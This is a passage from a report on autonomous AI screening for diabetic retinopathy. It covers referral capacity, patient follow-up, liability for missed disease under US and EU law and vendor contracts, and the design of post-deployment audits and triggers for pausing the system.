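| Thailand | Nothing; the method alternated by week | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Not stated |

The review gives both comparison figures for Thailand and reports that the smaller difference was not statistically significant.

Leigh and colleagues conclude that AI helps most where few patients would otherwise attend. The two largest gains, 42 and 37 points, came from ACCESS and the EyeArt study, where the comparison patients had a routine referral and no test result. Some of that pattern must come from the unequal comparison, because people who have just heard that something is wrong have more reason to go. When the comparison patients also had photographs taken and graded, the gains were between 12 and 24 points. A clinic that already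 photographs its patients should expect a gain in that range at best.

Several programmes gave patients help beyond reading their images. The EyeArt programme telephoned patients within two weeks to arrange the appointment, the Thai programme sent text reminders, and the Chinese programme included written treatment advice with the results. A clinic that buys only the software may not get the same attendance.

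The review also describes its result as one extra completed referral for every four patients screened. This should read "for every four patients referred", because the percentages are based only on referred patients. Most screened patients don't need a referral, so a clinic that planned from the review's wording would expect far too many visits.

### Appointments that go to healthy patients

When more patients attend, the eye department has to see those with false alarms or rejected photographs as well as those with disease. Suppose a programme as accurate as IDx-DR was in its US trial screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable disease. It also refers everyone whose photographs the software rejects, and the local eye department can offer 150 appointments a year. The table shows what happens if every referred patient wants to attend and the department books them in the order they come.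 It assumes that disease is as common among patients with rejected photographs as among the others, though in practice it tends to be more common.

| | Software rejects 100 patients | Software rejects 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 78 | 85 |
| False alarms | 75 | 82 |
| Rejected exams | 100 | 20 |
| Total referrals | 253 | 187 |
| Patients with disease who get one of the 150 appointments | 52 | 70 |

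Dilating drops could produce most of that difference, and 18 more people with disease would see a specialist without any extra appointments. Higher specificity would help in the same way. Some false alarms may recur, because a patient whose harmless deposits look like retinopathy will probably test positive again next year.

Poor attendance can hide a shortage of appointments. If 41% of the 253 referred patients attend, 150 places are more than enough for the roughly 104 people who come. If the programme then doubles attendance, about 207 people need those 150 places. Missed appointments also waste capacity, unless the department can give them to other patients.

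The Johns Hopkins researchers warn that even if everyone attended screening, outcomes across a population would not improve without access to specialists. According to 焦作网, the Tanzanian team also stresses that specialist care has to become easier to get. Specialist appointments are often scarcest in the places that could benefit most from automated screening.

### What to arrange before screening starts

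A clinic should first ask the eye department how many extra patients it can see each month. It can then compare that with the number of referrals from the test on its own patients, counting everyone the software flagged and everyone who still had no result after drops. If there are too few appointments, the clinic can have people recheck the positive results or start by screening fewer patients. Screening 500 people and seeing everyone referred is probably better than screening 1,000 and leaving half of those with disease waiting for an appointment.

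The eye department also needs to know whom to see first. If a report gives only "more than mild" as the result, a patient with early changes gets the same priority as one who may soon lose sight. EyeArt reports vision-threatening disease separately. If a product doesn't, a trained reader could look at the flagged photographs and put the urgent patients first without cancelling anyone's referral.

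Before the patient leaves, staff should book the appointment and explain, in a language the patient speaks well, that the disease is treatable and that good eyesight now doesn't rule it out. The patient also needs to know where to go, how to get there and whether she will be able to drive home. Leigh and colleagues list an immediate result, counselling, help with scheduling and a personal report as essential parts of the pathway. No trial has tested these separately, but booking and a short explanation need few resources, so clinics can start with them.

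Someone at the clinic has to keep a list of every patient with a positive result or a rejected exam, recording when each one heard the result, got an appointment and saw the specialist. A case should stay open until the specialist's report arrives and any treatment has begun. A booking is not enough to close it, and neither is a patient's word that they went, because in Punjab five of the nine patients who said they had followed the advice had gone to places with no eye care. Some patients will choose an eye doctor outside the usual network, so staff need to ask before recording them as lost.

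In Tanzania, patients in the AI group who went to the specialist did so after 11 days on average. Someone who has not gone after a month may well not go without a reminder, so that is a reasonable time to call. The caller should ask what got in the way, since a patient who can't afford the bus needs different help from one who is afraid of the injections.

People with negative results need a recall date too, because the next screen is the main chance to find disease that the test missed. In the earlier example, the software missed 13 people. If half of them came back a year later and the software had the same sensitivity, it would flag about six. If all 13 came back, it would flag about 11, or fewer if it tends to miss the same lesions twice.

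## Assigning liability for missed disease

A patient who loses sight after a false negative could sue the company that made the software, the clinic that ran it or the clinician who ordered the exam. No court seems to have published a judgment on an autonomous screening system, so lawyers have to argue from older cases. Stanford HAI (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. As of April 2025 there had been no notable malpractice suits over AI, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

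### What a patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her injury. For a clinician, US courts traditionally set that standard by what other doctors in the specialty usually do. The 2024 edition of the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, instead bases the standard on what medical professionals regard as competent, according to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A clinic that never follows up its referrals may therefore be negligent even if neighbouring clinics don't either.

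AJMC (2026) reports that US malpractice law holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI. Still, a doctor who simply relied on a negative result is probably fairly safe from liability. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) discusses eight scenarios set out by legal scholars, who expected liability in only two: the doctor ignores a correct recommendation for standard care, or follows a wrong one for non-standard care. In experiments, mock jurors often excused the doctor in the second. One of the paper's authors founded Digital Diagnostics, but the conclusion is plausible for eye screening, since a primary care doctor who cannot read a retina has no basis for overruling the software. She is more likely to be held liable if she knew something the software didn't, such as that the patient's vision had blurred.

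The vendor can be negligent too, for example if it tested the software on images it had also used for training. The patient can also sue under product liability law, where she has to show that a defective design or inadequate warnings caused her injury. In some cases she does not have to prove that the company was careless. US courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product.

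The known error rate makes a defect hard to prove. IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with the disease in its trial, and the FDA authorised it knowing that. One miss is therefore no evidence that the software was performing worse than it should. The patient would need to show, for example, that the version used performs below its labelled accuracy or that the company could reasonably have used a safer design.

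A vendor may still be liable after the FDA authorises its device. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, called premarket approval. IDx-DR reached the market by a different route, so that defence would be weaker for its maker.

### What Digital Diagnostics accepts

Digital Diagnostics' *Company Overview* states that the company "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The document gives no financial limit, exclusions or procedure for making a claim. The customer contract should contain these terms, but it does not appear to be public.

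The founder's published views suggest how the company might divide liability. According to the review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm if the clinic used it properly and on label, while the clinic remains responsible for using it properly. They would leave liability for assistive software with the clinician, who can judge the output independently.

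The table applies that position to LumineticsCore's label. It is an inference, and a clinic should check each row against its own contract.

| What went wrong | Would the undertaking probably apply? |
|---|---|
| The software cleared an eligible patient whom staff had photographed properly | Yes |
| Staff used a camera that the label does not list | No |
| The patient was under 22 or already had a diagnosis of DR | No |
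| The patient reported blurred vision and staff screened her anyway | Probably not |
| The software gave no result and nobody arranged an examination | Probably not |
| The software flagged the patient and nobody booked the appointment | No |
| The patient had glaucoma, which the software does not look for | Probably not |

Digital Diagnostics' leaflet *Testing for Diabetic Retinopathy* supports the answers on age, earlier diagnosis and blurred vision. But the company's *Closing the Care Gap* (2025) advertises that clinics need no specialist overread, so it could hardly blame a clinic for not having one.

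Even a generous promise by the vendor to accept liability would leave out most of the patients whom programmes fail. It would cover only those who went without specialist care after a wrong result. In the example based on the Tanzanian trial, about four times as many went without it after a correct result.

### The American Medical Association's policy

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has asked for this kind of undertaking since 2019. Under its policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability" when system failure or misdiagnosis directly causes harm. The AMA also wants developers to carry medical liability insurance and write their acceptance of liability into their contracts. The policy is a lobbying position, so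 patients and clinics cannot enforce it in court.

The AMA adds that an organisation should bear all the liability if its requirement to use AI prevents doctors from reducing a risk. It also opposes payment for systems whose contracts forbid customers to disclose flaws or patient harm. It wants the party that imposed or enforced such a clause to be liable for any harm.

Other AMA policies fit autonomous screening less well. One calls for a "qualified human," defined as a doctor able to provide the same service without AI, who can intervene in most AI-influenced decisions. Few primary care doctors could interpret a retinal photograph without AI. In June 2026 the AMA also adopted a policy that AI tools should be used at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. If lawmakers took up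 that idea, a clinician directing a system she cannot check might find it harder to argue that the vendor alone is responsible.

### What ordinary contracts do

Hanhart and colleagues use the term "liability sinks" for professionals who answer for AI decisions they have little control over. Three published contracts show how this can happen. iCare, which sells retinal screening software, published one for its ILLUME service (2023). The other two are Lunit's *Master License and Services Agreement* (2026) and DeepHealth's *End User License Agreement* (2026), from companies that sell software for reading other medical images.

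| | iCare | Lunit | DeepHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on what the vendor owes the clinic | Half of one month's fee | The past year's fees | The past year's fees |
| Main exceptions for patient harm | Gross negligence or intentional acts | Death or injury caused by negligence | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| A risk the clinic takes on | Checking that the specialist has acted on a referral sent through the service | Claims arising from the data it uploads | Claims arising from its own breaches, including alleged ones |

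The iCare terms matter most because iCare uses RetCAD, which at its maker's setting missed 30% of the disease it graded in Karlsburg. The terms exclude liability for misdiagnosis and personal injury, and a clinic must bring any claim within six months after its cause arises. A missed case may not be found until the next yearly screen, so the clinic could lose its claim before it learns of the error.

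Lunit's contract allows its products to be used only as an adjunct to a clinician's judgment, so a clinic that let them act alone would breach it. It also requires the clinic to indemnify Lunit, meaning cover its costs, for claims arising from "Customer Data", which includes uploaded images. Lunit could argue that this clause covers a claim over a misread X-ray. A court might well reject that argument, but a clinic would do better to have the wording changed before signing.

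These contracts do not bind the patient, who can still sue either party. They mainly determine which of the two ends up paying. An expert quoted by Patient Safety Learning warns that they can also make her case harder, because the defendants may rely on them while blaming each other. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) explores treating the parties as one enterprise instead, so that the patient would not have to work out which of them was at fault.

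### The EU directive and California's AB 316

A new EU law will make product liability claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. An injured patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

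She still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives her three kinds of help:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
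- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

A vendor cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient under these rules. It can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive does not set a number of missed cases above which a screening test counts as defective, so courts will have to decide what level of safety the public is entitled to expect.

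Each EU country must write the directive into its own law. Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update may bring a system under the new rules. Negligence claims against clinics or doctors will continue to follow national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. EU law does not tie liability directly to how autonomous a device is, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*.

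The United States has no equivalent federal law, and states have not settled on one approach (DelMonico, 2026, *AI in Healthcare*). California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes one narrow defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to clinics as well as vendors.

AB 316 gives patients no new right to compensation. A defendant can still dispute that the software caused the injury, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law will probably change little in eye screening, since a company that sells autonomous results would have struggled to use the software's autonomy as a defense.

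### Whether vendor liability makes screening safer

The argument for vendor liability is that the vendor, not the clinic, controls the model, its thresholds and its updates. A company that pays for missed cases has a reason to train operators well, block unapproved cameras and watch for a drop in accuracy. Digital Diagnostics (2023) also presents vendor liability as a way to widen access, presumably because clinics will be more willing to buy a system if they do not carry the risk.

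How strong this incentive is depends on how many misses lead to a payment. With the US trial's accuracy and a prevalence of 5%, the software misses about six people in every 1,000. Suppose each successful claim costs the vendor $500,000:

| Share of misses that lead to a payment | Vendor's expected cost per exam |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.30 |

A typical US payment for an exam is about $40, so a cost of $30 would force the company to improve its product or leave the market, while a cost of 30 cents would hardly affect its decisions. The true share is unknown but probably nearer the bottom of the table, because clinics and patients rarely trace later disease back to a missed result.

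Liability can also make a vendor less willing to look for errors, since a study that finds missed cases gives patients evidence against the vendor. DeepHealth requires customers to let one of its employees review research results before they publish them. Digital Diagnostics agreed to accept liability but did not join the London or veterans comparisons, so accepting liability does not guarantee that a vendor will be open about accuracy.

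If the incentive did become strong, it could push companies towards too many referrals. Suppose a missed case costs M and a false alarm costs F. The cheapest policy overall is to refer a patient when her probability of disease is above

F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $200 and a missed case costs $10,000, the cheapest policy is to refer anyone whose probability of disease is above about 2%. But if the vendor pays only for misses, its cheapest policy is to refer everyone. Regulators and customers limit this in practice. A US vendor would probably need FDA review to change its threshold substantially, and clinics would stop buying software that sent their specialists too many unnecessary referrals.

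A vendor could reduce its legal risk less visibly by rejecting more photographs, because a patient who gets no result can't sue over a wrong one. In Karlsburg, IDx-DR, whose maker accepts liability, gave far fewer patients a result than RetCAD did. That is consistent with such a strategy but only weak evidence for it, since ophthalmologists could not read most of the rejected photographs either.

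The promise also depends on the vendor's ability to pay. A faulty software version can miss the same kind of disease in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients. DeepHealth's contract requires it to carry at least $2 million of insurance against professional errors in total for all claims, and four payments of $500,000 would use up that minimum.

No study seems to have tested whether vendor liability reduces missed disease. It divides the cost fairly, because clinicians don't have to pay for errors they could not have caught. But it is probably a weak safety measure unless someone also checks a sample of the negative results, which would find missed patients and expose the vendor to a real risk of having to pay.

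### One missed case

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes, no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of DR. Her clinic screens her using LumineticsCore with the approved camera and gets a negative result. Seven months later her vision blurs, and a specialist finds macular edema that has permanently damaged her sight.

Her lawyer would first ask an expert to reread the stored photographs. Expert readers in the IDx-DR trial missed most of the central swelling that OCT found, so the photographs may look normal. If they do, the company can argue that a human reader would have missed the disease too. If the swelling is visible, she can show that the result was wrong, but she still has to explain why it was not just one of the errors expected from the published error rate. Test results for the software version used that day would help, but she would probably need a court order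 to get them.

The patient's claims against the clinic and the doctor look weaker, because staff followed the label and the doctor relied on an authorised test without being trained to second-guess it. But if the patient had mentioned blurred vision at the visit and nobody acted on it, she would have a strong negligence claim against the clinic, and the vendor would probably refuse to cover it.

She also has to prove that a correct result would have saved her sight. Suppose she had a 60% chance of reaching a specialist in time, and treatment then had a 70% chance of working. The combined chance is 42%, so she would lose in a US state that requires causation to be more likely than not, although a court might accept her word that she would have gone to the specialist. Some states instead award damages for the lost chance, which could give her roughly 42% of the full amount.

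In this version of events, everyone may have done their job, and the patient may receive no compensation. Digital Diagnostics' acceptance of liability might not help her, because it is not a promise to compensate everyone whose disease the software missed. The company's commitment would matter more to the clinic, which could ask it to pay for the clinic's legal defence and any settlement.

If she lived in Germany and the product had reached the market after 9 December 2026, she would have a better chance of getting the company's records and would not have to prove carelessness. She would still face the published miss rate and the question of whether earlier treatment would have helped.

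### Contract terms to ask for

A small clinic may not get all of these terms, but a vendor's refusal is useful information. The clinic should have its own lawyer and malpractice insurer read the draft, and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers results no clinician has reviewed.

- **A promise to defend and pay.** The vendor should cover the clinic and its staff against claims over wrong results from on-label use, whether or not anyone proves that the vendor was negligent.
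- **A complete list of exclusions.** It should name the cameras, patients and operator training that the promise depends on. If the vendor alleges misuse, the vendor should have to prove both the misuse and that it contributed to the miss.
- **A separate limit for patient injury.** A year's fees would be far too little for one patient's lost sight. The limit should reflect the size of a serious injury claim.
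- **Insurance the clinic can verify.** Ask for a certificate, the amount available per claim and in total, and notice of cancellation. Cover should continue after the contract ends, as DeepHealth's terms provide for some policies.
- **Enough time to claim.** The period should start when the clinic learns of a patient's claim, and should last at least as long as the patient herself has to sue.
- **No indemnity for misread images.** If the clinic has to cover claims arising from its data, the clause should exclude errors in reading photographs that the software accepted.
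- **Notice of changes.** The vendor should announce new versions and thresholds in advance, and let the clinic test them or leave without penalty. It should not be able to rewrite the liability terms on its own, as DeepHealth's agreement appears to allow.
- **Access to records.** The clinic needs the original images, quality scores, result and software version for every exam, even if the vendor goes out of business.
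- **Freedom to report errors.** Staff should be able to tell patients, regulators and other clinics about missed cases without the vendor's permission.
- **A remedy for false alarms.** A refund or a right to leave if referrals exceed an agreed rate would give the vendor a reason not to avoid misses by flagging everyone.

The contract should also state who contacts patients after a positive result or a rejected exam. This will nearly always be the clinic, and a promise about the software's accuracy is unlikely to cover a referral that nobody followed up.

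## Auditing the system after it goes live

A test before launch measures one version of the software, on one camera, with the staff and patients the clinic had at the time. Any of these can change later. Staff will notice a broken camera, but patients whose disease the software misses go home with a normal result, so a fall in accuracy may not lead to any complaints.

### What can change

A clinic may replace its camera, move it to a brighter room or lose the one assistant who was good at using it. The patients change too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways such changes can affect software. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a clinic begins screening nursing home residents and gets more patients with cloudy lenses. In concept drift, the link between the input and the right answer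 changes. For example, if the local eye department decides to see patients at an earlier stage of disease, some results that used to be correct become misses.

Screening also changes which patients a clinic screens later. In its first year, a clinic finds disease that has built up in people who had gone years without an exam. Once a specialist confirms DR, those patients no longer qualify for LumineticsCore, so the share of positive results should fall in the second year even if the software works as before. A clinic that doesn't expect this fall may mistake it for a software fault, but expecting it may also lead a clinic to explain away a real fault.

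Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that a software update meant to improve a system can make it worse.

### Staff may stop using it

Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in Beijing began using AI throughout its eye clinic in November 2025, from taking patients' histories to reading scans. Ophthalmologists kept control of decisions, so this was not autonomous screening, but it shows how far use can fall. *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026), which describes the results the team published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that five months after launch, staff used the AI in only 41 of the month's 1,113 examinations.

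The team then reduced the clicks and typing required, and the next month staff used the AI in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). Parker (2026), in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients*, notes that this comparison can't prove that the simpler design caused the whole rise. Poor accuracy was probably not the main obstacle to use. After training on 1,426 carefully labelled images, the system scored above 0.93 on a measure of how well it separates diseased from healthy eyes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

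Falling use of the system could also distort the other figures. Busy staff may skip the patients who are hardest to photograph, which would improve the rejection rate while leaving older patients unscreened. To catch this, a clinic can divide the number of exams by the number of patients who were due one, separately for each age group.

### The audit of Google's system in India

The most thorough published audit of an eye screening system in use covers Google's automated retinal disease assessment (ARDA), which nurses had tried in Thailand. Aravind Eye Hospitals has used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 people in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. At Aravind's diabetes clinics, patients were photographed and received a result from ARDA but had no full eye examination. At its other sites, an ophthalmologist examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely.

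About once a quarter, the auditors randomly sampled roughly 400 images from all the sites using ARDA. Three US ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, graded each image. Brant and colleagues analysed the 4,537 images from Aravind, one per patient, for which all three graders gave complete and matching grades. The images came from 45 sites and three makes of camera between January 2019 and July 2023.

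| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Sight-threatening disease, including macular edema |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Share of cases that got no referral | 0% | 3.7% |

All 146 people with severe or proliferative disease in gradable images got a referral. ARDA graded four of these cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral. The percentages imply that ARDA graded about 133 of the 146 and rejected the photographs of the other 13 or so, who were referred only because Aravind refers patients with rejected photographs.

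The zero is also uncertain, because with 146 cases the true miss rate could be as high as 2%. The table's first column gives little information about moderate retinopathy, which 411 people had and which should also lead to a referral. The 3.7% in the second column is about 15 people, all with macular edema. The sites had no OCT, so the graders could identify edema only from deposits near the macula and may have missed other cases that the software also missed.

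ARDA rejected 20.9% of the images, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. ARDA rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Staff could retake a photograph or use eye drops, so these percentages don't show how many patients ended up without a result. Brant and colleagues explain that the quality threshold was deliberately strict.

There are two reasons to expect slightly worse accuracy in practice. The audit left out images on which the three graders could not agree, and these were probably borderline cases that are also hard for software. Most of its authors also come from organisations with a stake in the result: Google and Verily, which worked on ARDA, and Aravind, which uses it. An outside team might have made the same choices, but it would have had less reason to want a good result.

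The audit is better evidence about the whole period than about any one part of it, because its 146 severe cases work out at about eight per quarter. If ARDA had got worse for three months after a bad update, the quarterly sample would probably not have shown it. Still, few companies have done such an audit. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large one after launch for any authorised eye AI, and they recommend that other makers publish their own despite the cost.

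### How many negatives to check

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses products such as ChestLink, points out that hospitals normally find reading errors by comparing radiologists' reports, which is impossible when software reads the film alone. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the films that the software called normal. An eye clinic can do the same with its negative results, but it needs to know how large a sample to take.

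If a reader checks n negative results and finds no missed disease, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of negatives with disease is about 3 ÷ n. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no disease is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The limit is about 3% after 100 such negatives and about 1% after 300.

A limit of 3% sounds reassuring, but misses make up a small share of negatives even when the software is poor. With sensitivity S, specificity C and prevalence P, the share of negatives that have disease is

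(1 − S) × P ÷ [(1 − S) × P + C × (1 − P)]

If 3% of negative results are missed cases, then at 5% prevalence and the US trial's specificity of 90.7%, the software's sensitivity is about 47%. A clinic that checks 100 negatives and finds no missed cases therefore can't rule out that its software misses half of all disease.

Detecting a moderate decline takes far more. If sensitivity falls from 87% to 75% at the same prevalence, the share of negatives with disease rises only from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The number of negatives needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real decline, is roughly

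[1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

| Prevalence | Missed cases per 1,000 negatives at 87% sensitivity | At 75% sensitivity | Negatives to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 64 | 280 |
| 10% | 15 | 30 | 590 |
| 5% | 7 | 14 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6,200 |

Among 1,200 negative results at 5% prevalence, the clinic should expect about nine missed cases if the software works as it did in the trial, and about 17 if sensitivity has fallen to 75%. A reasonable alarm level is 14 missed cases.

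A clinic that screens 1,000 people a year gets about 870 negatives. It would need almost 14 years to check 1,200 negatives if it checked 10% of them, or 17 months if it checked them all. Twenty such clinics that each check 10% and pool the results would reach 1,200 in about eight months. Pooling works well for detecting a bad software update, which affects every clinic, but it can hide a failing camera at one site.

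The calculation also assumes that the readers are always right. A reader who sees disease in 1% of healthy eyes would wrongly report about 12 misses in the 1,200, more than the nine real ones. A specialist should therefore confirm every apparent miss, ideally by examining the patient, who needs an appointment anyway if the miss is real.

### Cheaper checks for particular faults

A clinic can test a software update before using it, without waiting for new patients, by running the new version on a stored set of photographs with known disease. By the same formula, about 60 diseased cases are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 75%, compared with 1,200 negatives. As in the test before launch, most of the cases should be near the referral cut-off. The vendor has to allow test uploads and agree not to train on the photographs, because software trained on them will do well on the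 test even if it does worse on new patients. This check can't detect problems caused by a new camera or a new assistant.

The positive rate is easy to track and reveals false alarms well. If specificity falls from 91% to 80% at 5% prevalence, the share of patients who test positive rises from 13% to 23%. But the positive rate is nearly useless for finding missed disease. If sensitivity falls from 87% to 75% at the same prevalence, the software misses about twice as many people with the disease, yet the positive rate only drops from 13.2% to 12.6%, which no clinic would notice. A dashboard that shows only positive and rejection rates can therefore look normal despite the missed cases.

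Small, persistent changes in a system's results are easier to detect in a running total than in a single month's count. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of chest X-ray software, tracked each product's findings with a cumulative sum, which is a running total of how far results depart from those expected for the patients' age and sex. In a clinic that expects 11 positives a month, three extra in one month could easily be chance, but three extra every month for six months add up to 18, which would rarely happen by chance.

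### A routine with triggers for pausing

The clinic should set its triggers before launch, because it is tempting to explain away a bad figure once it appears. The table gives an example for a clinic that screens 250 people a quarter, with 5% prevalence, the US trial's accuracy and a rejection rate of 8% after drops. The limits in the first two rows are three standard deviations from the expected number, so the clinic's figures should seldom cross them by chance alone. The referral and subgroup limits are judgements, and a clinic should replace all the numbers with its own.

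| What to track | Expected | Trigger for pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected exams, each quarter | 20 | More than 33 |
| Positive results, each quarter | 30 | Fewer than 15 or more than 45 |
| Disease found in audited negatives | 9 in 1,200, pooled across clinics | 14 in 1,200, or a single missed case of proliferative disease |
| Referred patients seen by a specialist within three months | The clinic's own target | Fewer than half |
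| Rejection and positive rates by age, ethnic group, camera and operator | Each group's usual rate | Double the usual rate, with at least ten extra cases |

Each subgroup needs its own baseline. In the Indian audit, about a third of the patients were over 60. If that share had risen to half, the overall rejection rate would have gone from 20.9% to 23.7% with no change in the software, the cameras or the staff.

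While the system is paused, staff should still see patients, because turning them away could do more harm than the fault. They can keep taking photographs and send them to human graders until someone finds the cause. If the fault affects only one group or camera, the clinic can pause the system for that group or camera alone. When too few referred patients reach a specialist, human grading won't help, and the clinic should screen fewer new people until it has caught up.

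A confirmed fault also means that some patients may already have gone home with a wrong result, so the clinic needs to have graders reread the negatives since the last satisfactory audit. For the clinic in the example, that is about 200 sets of photographs with quarterly audits or 800 with yearly ones. To identify which exams to reread, the clinic needs a record of the software version, camera and operator for each one. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, on software for reading prostate biopsies, recommends similar records and suggests a decline after a scanner or software change as one of the triggers.

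Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that health systems need to decide who can override a result on the spot, who can suspend use across a unit and who can declare the system safe to restart. In a small clinic, one person may hold all three powers, but that person's bonus should not depend on the number of completed eye exams.

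### Why incident reports capture few misses

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if protecting the public requires urgent action. Hospitals and some other facilities also have reporting duties, but physicians' offices are exempt. Many of the primary care practices that run eye screening may therefore not have to report anything.

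This reporting system is poorly suited to capturing missed cases of DR. A single expected error probably doesn't count as a malfunction, and it becomes a reportable injury only if someone links the patient's vision loss to an old retinal photograph. At the US trial's accuracy and 5% prevalence, a provider that does 700 exams a year should expect to miss four or five cases, yet the FDA's database has only one report for the whole device category.

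Other medical AI shows a similar pattern. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Most concerned a blood glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes. None of the reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not record whether a health professional had filed them. Babic and colleagues argue that the forms suit devices that break, whereas AI may perform worse in one group of patients without breaking.

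Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the same US database and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports on 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no report in either source. The search matched devices by name and may have missed some reports, but the result suggests that many serious problems are discovered in other ways.

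The most common problems among the recalled devices concerned how people used them. Devices without a clinical study were recalled more often (7.8%) than those with one (2.6%), though the groups differed in other ways.

### Software updates and monitoring rules in 2026

US makers can now get many updates approved before they write them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the product's authorisation, the company doesn't need a new submission for each change. The company can then fix known weaknesses more easily and quickly, but a clinic can't rely on FDA announcements to learn that its software has changed, so the contract's clause on notice of changes matters more.

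The FDA has been slower to settle how makers should manage an AI device over its whole life. It published draft guidance in January 2025, which will be a recommendation even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

Some independent monitoring is starting. In August 2026 ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its existing network for reporting device problems (ECRI, 2026), and it has since won an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. That could reveal problems too small for any one hospital to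 detect. But the project is recruiting hospitals, and much autonomous eye screening happens in primary care. Each clinic there, or its network, will still have to pay someone to read the negatives.

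## Deciding whether to widen a system's authority

Once a screening system has run well for a year or two, someone will probably suggest giving it more to do. A vendor may offer to add glaucoma to the eye exam, or a hospital may want the software to discharge patients or prescribe drugs. A good record at the current task is only weak evidence that the system will be safe at a new one.

### What makes eye screening manageable

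Screening for DR is fairly easy to supervise. The software answers one fixed question and can only refer or re-screen. A specialist can check its answers and see the patients it rejects, and an audit can count its mistakes. Wider tasks lack some of these features:

| | Adding glaucoma to the eye exam | Renewing prescriptions | Diagnosing any primary care patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question fixed? | Yes, though there are now two | Partly; the right questions depend on the drug | No; the patient chooses what to bring up |
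| Can someone check the answer? | Yes, but a photograph alone is not enough | Only partly; doctors disagree, and harm may take months to appear | Sometimes, after tests or time |
| Where do rejected cases go? | An eye specialist | A doctor, who must act before the medicine runs out | A clinician, who may have to start again |
| What can the software do? | Refer | Continue a treatment | Anything from advice to treatment |
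| Can the clinic count errors? | Yes, with a second audit | Only if someone links a later illness to the renewal | Only with long follow-up |

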